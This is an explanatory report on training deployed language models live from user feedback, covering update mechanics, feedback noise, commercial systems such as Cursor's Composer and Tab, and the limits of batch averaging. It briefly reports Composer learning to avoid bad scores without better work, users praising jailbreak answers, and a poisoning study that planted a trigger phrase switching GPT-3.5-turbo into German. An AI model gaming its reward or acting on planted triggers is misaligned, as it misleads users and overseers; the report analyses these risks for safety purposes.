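# Online learning from user feedback in deployed language models: why immediate updates raise different safety problems than batch training

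## What does it mean for a deployed model to learn from its users?

Online learning from user feedback means training a language model on its users' reactions while they are using it. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how probable each next token is. Most companies don't change the weights of a released model. They save what users do, train a new version on it, and test that version before releasing it. A few systems shorten this process or skip parts of it, so a correction typed in the morning can change the answers other people get in the afternoon.

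In batch training, developers collect many examples, train the model on them together and test the result before users receive it. With live updating, the model's weights change in response to current user interactions, and users receive the changed model with little or no delay.

### One training step, with numbers

Training needs an example of a good output and a loss, which is a number that is high when the model gave that output a low probability. The gradient measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate controls how far.

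A toy model with a single weight *w* chooses between a short answer and a long one. It picks the short answer with probability σ(*w*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), which is 50% when *w* is 0. A user then says the short answer was the right one. The loss, −ln σ(*w*), is 0.693, and its slope is σ(*w*) − 1 = −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05, which raises the probability of the short answer to 51.2% and lowers the loss to 0.668. With a learning rate of 2, the same feedback would have raised the weight to 1 and the probability to 73%.

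When one step uses several examples, the training program first averages their slopes. If seven of ten users want the short answer and three want the long one, the average slope is −0.2, and at the lower learning rate *w* moves only to 0.02. Either way, the next user gets the new *w*, whatever that user prefers. Large models work the same way, with billions of slopes at once. To save memory, many developers freeze the main weights and train an adapter (often a type called LoRA), which is a small set of extra weights added to the main ones. Below, an update means one change to the weights computed from training examples, however many steps it takes.

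### What users give back

The most direct feedback is a rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart under an answer, but users seldom give one. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google, covering about 36,000 turns by 372 developers, and found ratings on 0.6% of the turns. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports heart reactions on roughly 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot.

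Users reveal much more in their replies to the model. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) looked for feedback in the first 300 multi-turn conversations of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 different models. After non-English and offensive chats were removed, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained feedback, with 101 cases in all. In 37 cases, the user repeated or rephrased the request. In 24 they asked for clarification, in 18 they pointed out an error and said how to fix it, in 13 they pointed out an error without saying how to fix it, and in only 9 they praised the response.

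In writing and coding tools, users also give feedback by editing a draft or by accepting or rejecting a suggestion. Accepting or rejecting takes one keystroke, which the user would have made anyway. The code editor Cursor trains on these decisions. Chat has no close counterpart because, as Nam and colleagues point out, chat users don't necessarily accept anything.

### How a reaction becomes an update

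Suppose an assistant drafts an email and the user rewrites part of it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that three training methods can use the same edit.

Supervised fine-tuning treats the rewritten email as the correct output and raises its probability token by token, as in the toy example. But people stop editing once a text is acceptable, so the final version may still be far from good.

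Preference training makes a weaker assumption, that the rewritten email is better than the draft. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*₊ and a worse one *y*₋, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right)$$

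where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β controls how far the model may move from that copy. A step on this loss makes the preferred answer likelier and the other one less likely, and it moves the weights most where the model had the order wrong.

Users usually rate a single answer, for example with a thumbs-down, without seeing an alternative. For such data, *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss that needs only the label "desirable" or "undesirable". It measures how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the frozen copy, and pushes that figure above a baseline for desirable answers and below it for undesirable ones. KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion weights.

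Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each answer. The model generates answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For the email, more editing could mean a lower score. Where ratings are scarce, developers usually train a second model to predict them and use its predictions as the reward. Han and colleagues did this, training the second model on a million responses labelled by whether a user had left a heart.

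Developers normally combine these methods. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes current practice as supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, spread over many stages. Developers can run any of these methods once a quarter or after every message.

### Frozen weights, live weights and saved notes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, summarizes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Han and colleagues' work at Meta is a fair example. They gathered users' reactions, trained for one to two days on 256 processors, then compared three finished candidates on live traffic, with at least a million prompts for each.

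By contrast, the Oxford group describes an imaginary assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Evaluators test CodeBot before release, but by month six its users are talking to a model whose weights differ from those tested. The results of safety tests on such a system can therefore become outdated.

A chatbot that recalls a user's name usually does so without any training. Software saves a note and adds it to the model's input in the next conversation, leaving the weights unchanged. Systems that look up documents work in much the same way. The difference between saved notes and training matters most when something goes wrong. Anyone with access can open a saved note, see that it is false and delete it. A lesson in the weights is harder to remove because it is spread across small changes to a great many numbers that also serve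 other purposes. The Oxford group likens removing it to brain surgery. An operator can restore an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) or delete a whole adapter, but that also discards everything else the model learned in the meantime.

### Four settings that vary separately

"Live" learning involves four choices that a developer can make separately. The first is the number of examples per update. The second is the serving delay, the time between a piece of feedback and the first answer from a model that has learned from it. The third is the scope of an update, which is whether the changed model serves one session, one user, one organisation or everyone. The fourth is how much the model is checked before it is served, which can range from not at all to weeks of testing.

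A code-completion company might pool 200,000 acceptances and rejections every two hours, train on them together, run a ten-minute automatic test and send the new weights to all its customers. A translation agency might train an adapter on one translator's correction of a single legal term, then hold it for nine days until a lawyer has approved the term and the adapter has passed a full set of test translations. Only the agency's staff would receive it. These updates differ in how much feedback they use, how soon they are deployed, how many people receive them and how thoroughly they are tested.

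Either firm could change one setting and keep the others. For example, the agency could serve its adapter within a second, or share it with every client. A delay protects users only if someone uses it to check the update. If the agency kept the nine-day delay but dropped the lawyer and the tests, a wrong term would still reach the translators, only later.

### How noisy is the feedback?

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied feedback in real logs from LMSYS, where people mostly try out and compare models, and WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback was common, but very little of it was positive. The second user message contained feedback in 58% of the LMSYS conversations and 88% of the WildChat ones.

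GPT-4o-mini, prompted with worked examples, caught only 36% of the feedback in these conversations, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. A system that trains on extracted feedback therefore inherits these detection errors, in addition to any mistakes in the feedback itself.

In samples of 1,000 messages per group, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. The team read these requests and found that users were praising the model for answering inappropriate ones. Many of the LMSYS cases were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, in which users praised the model to encourage it to continue. Training that reinforces all praised answers would reinforce these too. Complaints seemed less affected by this problem. Refusals made up under 3% of responses and were about equally common whether or not users complained, so most complaints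 were about poor answers.

Liu and colleagues then trained two models of 7 billion weights, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways. KTO used only whether the feedback was good or bad. The other runs used supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 answers rewritten by GPT-4o-mini, which either saw the user's complaint or worked from the original request alone. These are the scores with WildChat data, where higher is better:

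| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Good/bad labels, KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random answers, rewritten from the request | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten from the request | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

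Much of the gain over the starting models comes from copying GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. The last two rows isolate the effect of the complaint itself. It helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but hurt on WildBench, whose requests are longer and harder. The team suggests this may be because WildBench users spell out what they want, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows instructions less closely.

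In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) attribute much of the problem to grading, since language models scored the answers in this kind of study. They planted errors in 500 answers, four ways each, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account. Then they asked models to repair the answers, with or without a user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% with the complaint and 86.3% without; the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. On 1,000 real complaints, the figures were 89% and 70% for Gemini, and 53% and 26% for Qwen. Yet among the real cases where only the repair made with the complaint had resolved it, a strong judge model chose that repair 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

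That weakens the case against feedback but doesn't settle it. The experiment revised answers without training a model, and on the real complaints, human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a repair had worked (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). It also started from filtered data. A model judged that only 47.9% of the extracted feedback would apply to anyone asking the same question. Much of the feedback it dropped reflected personal taste, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later wants it vegan. Learning from such a remark is useful if only that user receives the update, but harmful if everyone does.

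In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) have the model score its own answer twice, first without the user's next message and then with it. Training lowers the probability of the tokens that score worse the second time. After training on 14,000 logged WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, including a rise from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding prompts. Noisy feedback can evidently improve a model, at least when the model is trained in bulk on curated logs.

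Some user reactions are themselves misleading, and extracting them more accurately won't remove the error. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be pleased with code that is subtly wrong. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on Meta's production chat models, reports that users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up at the end of the conversation, during the pleasantries.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tracked the consequences over many nights in small agents that trained each night on the day's apparent successes. A separate model identified these successes from the reactions of simulated users. In a customer-service test, the customers could not see whether the agent had completed the task. The separate model classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the resulting training examples were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.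 In a shopping test, an earlier version of that model misclassified polite goodbyes as approval. Three of five agents trained on one to three such messages on the first night, fell to scores of 0 to 3 out of 100 the next day and never recovered, while agents trained on the true outcomes reached 62. These agents had only 0.6 billion weights, so a larger model might not fail so fast.

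## Which systems update from live use, and how do they work?

Kongsilp's agents trained once a night on simulated customers. A few commercial products train on real customers several times a day, and research prototypes change their weights after a handful of messages or a single answer. The best-documented products come from Cursor, a code editor with its own language models. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought it, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the editor is now called Grok Build, but its engineers described their training loops under the old name.

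### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out tasks a developer describes. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding projects, which work well because one computer can imitate another almost perfectly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out that the person giving the instructions is much harder to imitate. Training on live use replaces the simulated person with real customers.

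Each cycle starts with the editor recording how developers respond to Composer's work, usually within an hour of an edit. Software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, and the training program adjusts all of the model's weights, not just an adapter. Cursor then runs automatic tests on the new checkpoint and deploys it if the scores don't drop significantly. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers can use several versions of Composer in a single day.

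Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and answers arrived 10.3% faster. The post gives no margins of error. Effects of two or three percent are hard to detect in a small sample, which fits the engineers' remark that the training signal is noisy and needs large batches to show any progress. Composer also learned a few ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work, and the engineers had to change the reward to prevent this.

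These gains are from an older model. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5 and credits the new model's improvement to more training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods.

### Tab: when is a suggestion worth showing?

Cursor's other live model, Tab, predicts a developer's next edit and suggests it, and the developer presses the Tab key to accept. It runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. Bad suggestions break people's concentration, and the code on the screen sometimes isn't enough to predict the next edit, so a good model must also show nothing when a suggestion is unlikely to be right.

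One solution is a filter. GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, had one in 2022 that computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and the fate of the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a different approach, which trains Tab itself to hold back. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

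$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

At a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected reward is 0.15, so the model does better by showing the suggestion. At 10%, it is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. The break-even point is 25%, where the reward for one acceptance offsets the penalty for three rejections. Rewards of 0.9 for an acceptance and −0.1 for a rejection would move the break-even point to 10%.

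The model never receives *p* as an input. It sometimes shows a suggestion and sometimes doesn't, and training makes behaviour that earned a positive reward more likely in similar code. Over many examples, this pushes it towards suggesting only where acceptances are frequent enough to outweigh the rejections. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated, and also depends on the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to make another.

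The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If developers had been accepting 30 of every 100 suggestions, the new model would show 79 in the same situations, and they would accept 38.4% of those, or about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49, so developers would get about as much useful code with far fewer interruptions. Jackson and colleagues don't report how well a model updated less often would have done with the same feedback, so the figures support training on acceptances and rejections more clearly than they support doing it every two hours.

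### Why developers want fresh data

The engineers do have a mathematical reason for the hurry. Tab learns through policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning techniques based on this equation:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *J* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the developer's code, and *a* is the model's action, such as showing a particular suggestion. π_θ(*a*|*s*) is the probability the model assigned to that action. For each action, the training program computes the change in the weights that would make the action more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results.

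The subscript under the 𝔼 matters most, because it requires the average to run over actions chosen by the model with its current weights. Such data is called on-policy, meaning it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. Each update changes the weights, so clicks collected before it are responses to an older version. To get new on-policy data, Cursor has to deploy the new checkpoint to users. Deploying a Tab checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which the engineers want to shorten. Composer's engineers also give the need for on-policy data as the reason for their five-hour cycle.

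Suppose the old Tab model showed a suggestion in 80% of situations of a certain kind, and an update has cut this to 20%. Shown suggestions are then four times as common in the old logs as they should be. The trainer can correct for this by weighting each case by its new probability divided by its old one, which gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a shown suggestion and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a blank. As the two versions differ more, a few rare cases get very large weights. The problem is worse for long answers. If every token in a 100-token answer has become 5% more likely, the whole answer has become about 131 times more likely. Trainers commonly correct each token separately and stop an example from changing the model any further once its ratio leaves a narrow range. No correction can supply users' reactions to suggestions that the old model never made.

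In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested how old the training data can get. Their prototype trains an adapter in the background while an agent works, and loads each new version into the running server. Small deployments produce little data, so the prototype stores conversations in a buffer and reuses them for several updates. In the test, an 8-billion-parameter model had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. A program scored the outcome, and no users were involved.

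With one standard reinforcement learning method, results improved as the maximum age of stored conversations rose from 1 to 5 to 25 updates, but training collapsed at 50. A self-distillation method, which can learn from written feedback as well as a score, still worked at 50 and had the best results overall. The model trained this way followed the rules in 61% of scenarios it had not yet trained on, compared with 28% for a model that only received earlier examples in its prompt. The stream contained only 100 scenarios, so a small operator can apparently reuse its data within limits.

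A small operator may not have enough user feedback to train on. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source copy of the Tab loop. Its editor plugin counts a suggestion as rejected if the user edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a suggestion the user is still reading may be counted as rejected. The team had too few users to train on this feedback, so it used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score the suggestions. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, just above that of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same series. But DeepSeek-V3.1 provided both the training reward and the final scores, so part of the gain may reflect biases in its scoring.

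### Sona: new weights every ten minutes

Sona chooses songs for Yandex Music, a streaming service. It works rather like a language model. Every track has a three-part code, and Sona generates the code of the next track from a listener's history. Listeners give feedback by playing songs to the end, skipping them or occasionally liking one.

The servers load new weights every ten minutes, but a listener's actions take longer to affect the weights in use. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) gives a median delay of 45 minutes and a 99th percentile of 60 minutes. Software first waits at least 15 minutes to group a listener's actions into a session. The session then passes through filters and a queue before training, and the servers get the new weights at the next upload.

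The filters remove bots, fraud and very short listening histories. They also remove traffic from models that Yandex is only evaluating, so that those models' choices don't enter the training data. The report's description of the update loop includes no test of the new weights between upload and use.

Sona learns from logged behaviour by supervised training, so it doesn't depend on the policy gradient equation. Its engineers still rebuild each listener's history as it stood when the model chose the song, because otherwise the model would train on information it didn't have at the time.

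In a seven-day test on smart speakers, with 15% of users in each group, Sona raised the number of active users by 4.53%, listening time by 6.30% and likes by 11.42%. These are large effects for a mature product, but they can't be attributed to live updating, because the test compared Sona as a whole with an older system that chained together more than 15 programs for finding candidate songs and several more for ranking them. Yandex has not yet given Sona to all its listeners. It wants to run a trial lasting several months, and it is investigating why Sona draws on a smaller part of the catalogue than the old system did.

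### OpenClaw-RL: learning from the next message

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a training system for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The agent learns from the user's replies. Serving, judging and training run as separate programs, so the user can keep talking while the model trains on earlier turns.

A judge model reads each answer with the user's next message and votes +1, −1 or 0 several times. The majority vote becomes the reward. If the message also contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge condenses it into a short hint. The system adds this hint to the original prompt and then trains much as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, which uses the user's message instead.

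A hint can greatly change the probability of a token, which makes training unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore cap this change, at a factor of about 2.7 per token in their main experiment. In a separate experiment on tool use, answers grew longer during training. By the end, half of the answers reached the length limit when training had no cap, compared with a fifth when it had one.

For the main experiment, a language model played three people who used OpenClaw for different jobs. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The agent, a model of 4 billion weights, took a training step after every 16 samples, so the serving delay depended on how quickly the users produced them. The team counted the sessions until the agent's first answer suited the user three times in a row, before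 the user had stated any preference. These are the averages over the three users, where lower is better:

| Method | One model shared by all three | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Saved notes (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints carry more information than scores but are much rarer, which is probably why they did so badly alone. When each person had a separate model, updating its weights was no faster than saving notes with Mem0. For the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for notes. Weight updates were faster than notes only when all three people shared a model.

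Wang and colleagues suggest that the three preferences reinforced one another. A simpler explanation may be that three people fill a batch of 16 faster than one. The three also asked for different kinds of work, so the model could choose the style based on the request. Two students who wanted opposite styles would have been a harder test of sharing. The preferences were also shallow, since automatic checks looked for bold text, a minimum length or phrases such as "well done!"

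Some personal agents put off training until their users are away. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) uses idle periods to repair an agent's past attempts, verify the repairs and train on them. MetaClaw also updates its weights while users are inactive. How long a correction takes to reach the deployed model therefore depends on the user's habits. A correction made at nine in the morning might wait until lunch, while one made just before lunch might wait only a few minutes.

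### One update per answer

A server can also train the model on each answer immediately after generating it. Derehag (2026), in *Online Learning for LLMs*, measured the overhead of doing this. Computing a gradient requires the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing its output. Servers normally discard most of them. A separate trainer that receives only the text must run the model over it again to recompute them, whereas a server that keeps them can train immediately.

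Derehag compared the two arrangements on six questions about short passages, using a model of 1.5 billion weights and an adapter of about 1.1 million. Both took one training step after each answer, and the next question went to the updated model. Both also trained on the same recorded answers, in the same order. For six answers of 64 tokens each, the costs were:

| | Separate trainer | Same server |
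|---|---|---|
| Producing the answers | 30.1 s | 32.3 s |
| Logging and rereading the text | 0.5 s | none |
| Running the model again | 34.1 s | none |
| Computing gradients and updating | 48.4 s | 44.9 s |
| Saving checkpoints | 0.5 s | none |
| Transfer and other overhead | 0.8 s | under 0.01 s |
| Total | 114.4 s | 77.3 s |
| Peak memory on the server while answering | 3.04 GiB | 16.06 GiB |

Training on the server cut the time to the next usable adapter by about a third. Derehag checked twelve updates, six with these answers and six with shorter ones, and each time the adapter was bit-for-bit identical to the one the slower arrangement produced from the same examples in the same order.

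The faster arrangement also wrote no log of the training text and no durable checkpoint, but it was faster because it didn't run the model twice. Writing the log and checkpoint took the separate trainer only about one second out of 114. An operator could therefore keep a permanent record of every update with little delay, at least for an adapter this small.

The main drawback is memory use. The separate trainer also needed about 16 GiB, but on another machine and after the user had received the answer. On a busy server, the memory used for updates could have gone to other people's requests. The saving would probably also shrink in a less controlled setting. A separate trainer could process a known answer's tokens in parallel, or combine examples from several users. And if a user rewrites a draft, the stored activations belong to the old text, so the server has to do new calculations for the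 edited part. Derehag measured the resources an update uses, but did not determine whether it teaches the model anything useful.

Some systems that update this quickly don't use feedback. In test-time training, a model trains on the inputs it receives during use, for instance by fitting a temporary adapter to the earlier parts of a long document. *SOMA* (2026) trains an adapter within a single conversation so that a small model can take over from a larger, more expensive one. The small model trains on the larger model's answers and takes over only once its own answers are similar enough. If the conversation moves to something unfamiliar, the system switches back to the larger model. Because such systems don't learn from users' feedback, they can update very quickly without being exposed to bad feedback.

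### How much feedback goes into each update?

The commercial systems update quickly, but they learn from many people at once. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million in the time Cursor needs for one training step, although Cursor doesn't say how many of them the trainer uses. Composer's cycle takes in billions of tokens, and Sona trains on a continuous stream of sessions from many listeners. Heavy traffic lets these companies train on large batches of fresh data. A company with a thousandth of Cursor's traffic would have to wait longer, reuse old data or train on less.

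The prototypes use very little data per update, with OpenClaw-RL training on 16 samples per step and Derehag's experiment on a single answer. Neither trained on a real person's corrections, because OpenClaw-RL simulated its users and Derehag used recorded answers. So the evidence that live feedback improves a product comes from large batches, while the evidence that a model can adapt within a few conversations comes from simulated users with simple preferences.

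### Chatbots, past and present

Microsoft's Tay, often cited as the classic failure of live learning, shows how quickly people will attack a public chatbot but provides little evidence about weight updates. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of these posts only repeated users' words on request, which requires no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not explain whether or how the conversations had changed the model's weights.

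Meta's BlenderBot 3x is better documented, and it used batch training. Its predecessor, BlenderBot 3, talked to the American public on a website where users could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the new model on a fixed set of those conversations from August to November 2022. About 30% of participants had been toxic or had tried to provoke the chatbot. Because training came months after the feedback, Meta had time to pay crowdworkers to check a sample of messages. It used their judgements and the users' ratings to train a reward model, which helped to separate good examples from bad. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new model's responses as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

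Less is publicly known about today's chatbots. Cursor's Tab engineers wrote that most other developers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data, and give users new weights only in a named release every few months. Han and colleagues describe a broadly similar process at Meta, with days of training followed by tests on live traffic. But the Cursor account is more than a year old and comes from a competitor. It remains unknown whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also made smaller, unannounced weight changes during 2026, and how often. An unchanged model name wouldn't rule out such changes, since Cursor could replace Composer's weights several times a day without renaming it.

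## Does averaging over a batch remove bad feedback?

Jackson and colleagues train Composer on large batches because their customers' feedback is noisy. People also argue that averaging makes training safer, because one bad correction should disappear among thousands of good ones. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists this expected dilution among the reasons people have considered training on user feedback low-risk. The argument holds as long as users' errors are independent, but fails when many users make the same error or one user makes it deliberately and often.

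### What averaging does to independent errors

Suppose every example in a batch of *B* gives the slope the developer wants plus an error *e*ᵢ. The errors are zero on average and have a variance (average squared size) of σ², which is unrelated to the function σ(*w*) used earlier. The training program averages the examples, so the error in the update is the average of the *e*ᵢ. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e_i\right)=\frac{1}{B^2}\left(\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(e_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(e_i,e_j)\right)=\frac{B\sigma^2}{B^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

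The covariances measure how much two errors tend to go in the same direction. Independent errors have zero covariance, so the second sum is zero. The typical error is then the square root of the variance, σ/√*B*, so a batch a hundred times larger has a tenth of the error.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for this pattern while training a model of 30 billion weights on maths problems, with eight answers per problem. From 64 to 1,024 problems per batch, the average gradient shrank almost as fast as 1/√*B*, as expected if it is mostly noise. It then shrank more slowly. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 problems reduced the gradient to 82% of its former size, whereas pure noise would have fallen to 71%. Once most of the noise has gone, a larger batch uses more data for little further benefit.

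In the toy model from the start of the report, a weight *w* of 0 gives the short answer a probability of 50%. Suppose 999 users say the short answer was right, and one wrongly says the long answer was. The average slope is −0.499, compared with −0.5 if all 1,000 had been right. With a learning rate of 0.1, *w* moves to 0.0499 instead of 0.05, so the wrong correction shrinks the step by 0.2%. If it had arrived alone, at the same learning rate, it would have moved *w* to −0.05.

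### Small steps average too

That last comparison is unfair to small updates, because it lets one correction take as long a step as a thousand. If each correction gets a thousandth of the learning rate instead, the two procedures are nearly the same. With learning rate η and slopes *g*ᵢ, they end at

$$w_{\text{batch}}=w_0-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i(w_0)\qquad\qquad w_{\text{sequential}}=w_0-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i(w_{i-1})$$

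The only difference is that the program computes each slope at the starting weight for the batch and at the latest weight for the sequence of single updates. While *w* moves from 0 to 0.05, the slope for a correct example changes only from −0.5 to −0.4875. A thousand single updates therefore end at 0.0493, compared with 0.0499 for the batch. Small single updates also average out errors, but they do so over many steps instead of within one.

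Large models can also learn one example at a time. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tested batch sizes from 4,096 sequences down to one. Other researchers had found tiny batches unstable, and Marek and colleagues traced much of this instability to one setting in Adam, the algorithm most developers use to turn gradients into weight changes. Adam divides each weight change by the typical size of recent gradients, and the setting controls how quickly older gradients lose influence. At a common value of 0.95, their influence halves every 13.5 steps. That is about 6,900 sequences at a batch size of 512, but only 13 or 14 at a batch size of one. Raising the setting to 0.9999 brings the figure for single sequences back to about 6,900. With this change, a model of 1.3 billion weights trained on single sequences did better than the same model trained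 by a standard recipe with batches of 512. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model on maths also worked at a batch size of one.

In these experiments, the best learning rate for single sequences was about a third of the best one for batches of 1,024, not a thousandth. Because Adam evens out the length of its steps, one sequence could shift the weights roughly a third as much as a whole batch did, and later sequences had to undo whatever was peculiar to it. This did no harm because nobody was using the models while they trained.

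A larger batch also does not automatically teach a model more. Li and colleagues found that their model learned about the same amount from each answer at batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 problems, provided they raised the learning rate along with the batch size. When they doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same score.

With live updating, people use the intermediate models. Suppose the toy model takes 1,000 steps, one per correction, with a learning rate of 0.01, and 100 of the corrections are wrong. If the wrong ones all arrive first, perhaps because a false rumour is spreading, the probability of the short answer falls from 50% to 39%, and anyone who asks then gets the worse model. The 900 correct ones then raise the probability to 88%. If the wrong ones arrive last, the probability ends at 77%. Training on all 1,000 together,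 in ten steps with a learning rate of 1, would bring it to 85% regardless of the order, and users would receive only the final version.

### A correction the user can see

Very small steps avoid these swings, but a user who has just corrected the model won't notice any improvement. If the toy model gives the right answer 10% of the time, one correction at a learning rate of 0.1 raises this to 10.8%. Reaching 60% takes about 40 such corrections, or a single correction at a learning rate of 2.9.

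If the model already answers a question correctly 90% of the time and a user "corrects" it with something false, the same learning rate lowers the probability of the right answer to 40%. The calculation is the same as the first one with the right and wrong answers swapped, because the loss doesn't depend on which user is right. A false correction also has a larger effect than a true confirmation, because when the model is 90% sure, the slope from a contradiction is nine times as steep as the slope from an agreement.

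An experiment on a commercial model found the same trade-off. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo on one example at a time. Some of the examples taught it to switch into German after a certain phrase. They needed 90 of these examples to make the switch work more than 80% of the time at the lowest learning rate, but only 20 at a rate sixteen times higher.

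If one unchecked correction can change the next answer for every user, a wrong correction can too. Averaging does not solve this problem, but a developer can avoid it in other ways. The developer can limit a large update to the user who gave the correction, so that an error harms mainly that user (although within a single session an attacker's own messages may be the entire batch). The developer can also save the correction as a note, which changes the next answer without training, or have someone check that the correction is true before the model learns from it.

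### Errors that point the same way

The variance formula assumed that the errors are zero on average and independent. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the covariances no longer vanish, and the variance of the average becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{B}\bigl(1+(B-1)\rho\bigr)$$

As *B* grows, the variance of the batch average approaches ρσ² instead of zero. With a correlation of 0.01, a batch of 10,000 examples is as noisy as 99 independent ones, and a batch of any size is at least as noisy as 100 independent ones.

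A constant bias is worse, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all. If 60% of users share a misconception, more feedback moves the toy model closer to giving the wrong answer 60% of the time, which is where the slopes balance. Kongsilp's customer-service agents had this problem, since most of the customers who thanked them could not see that the task had failed.

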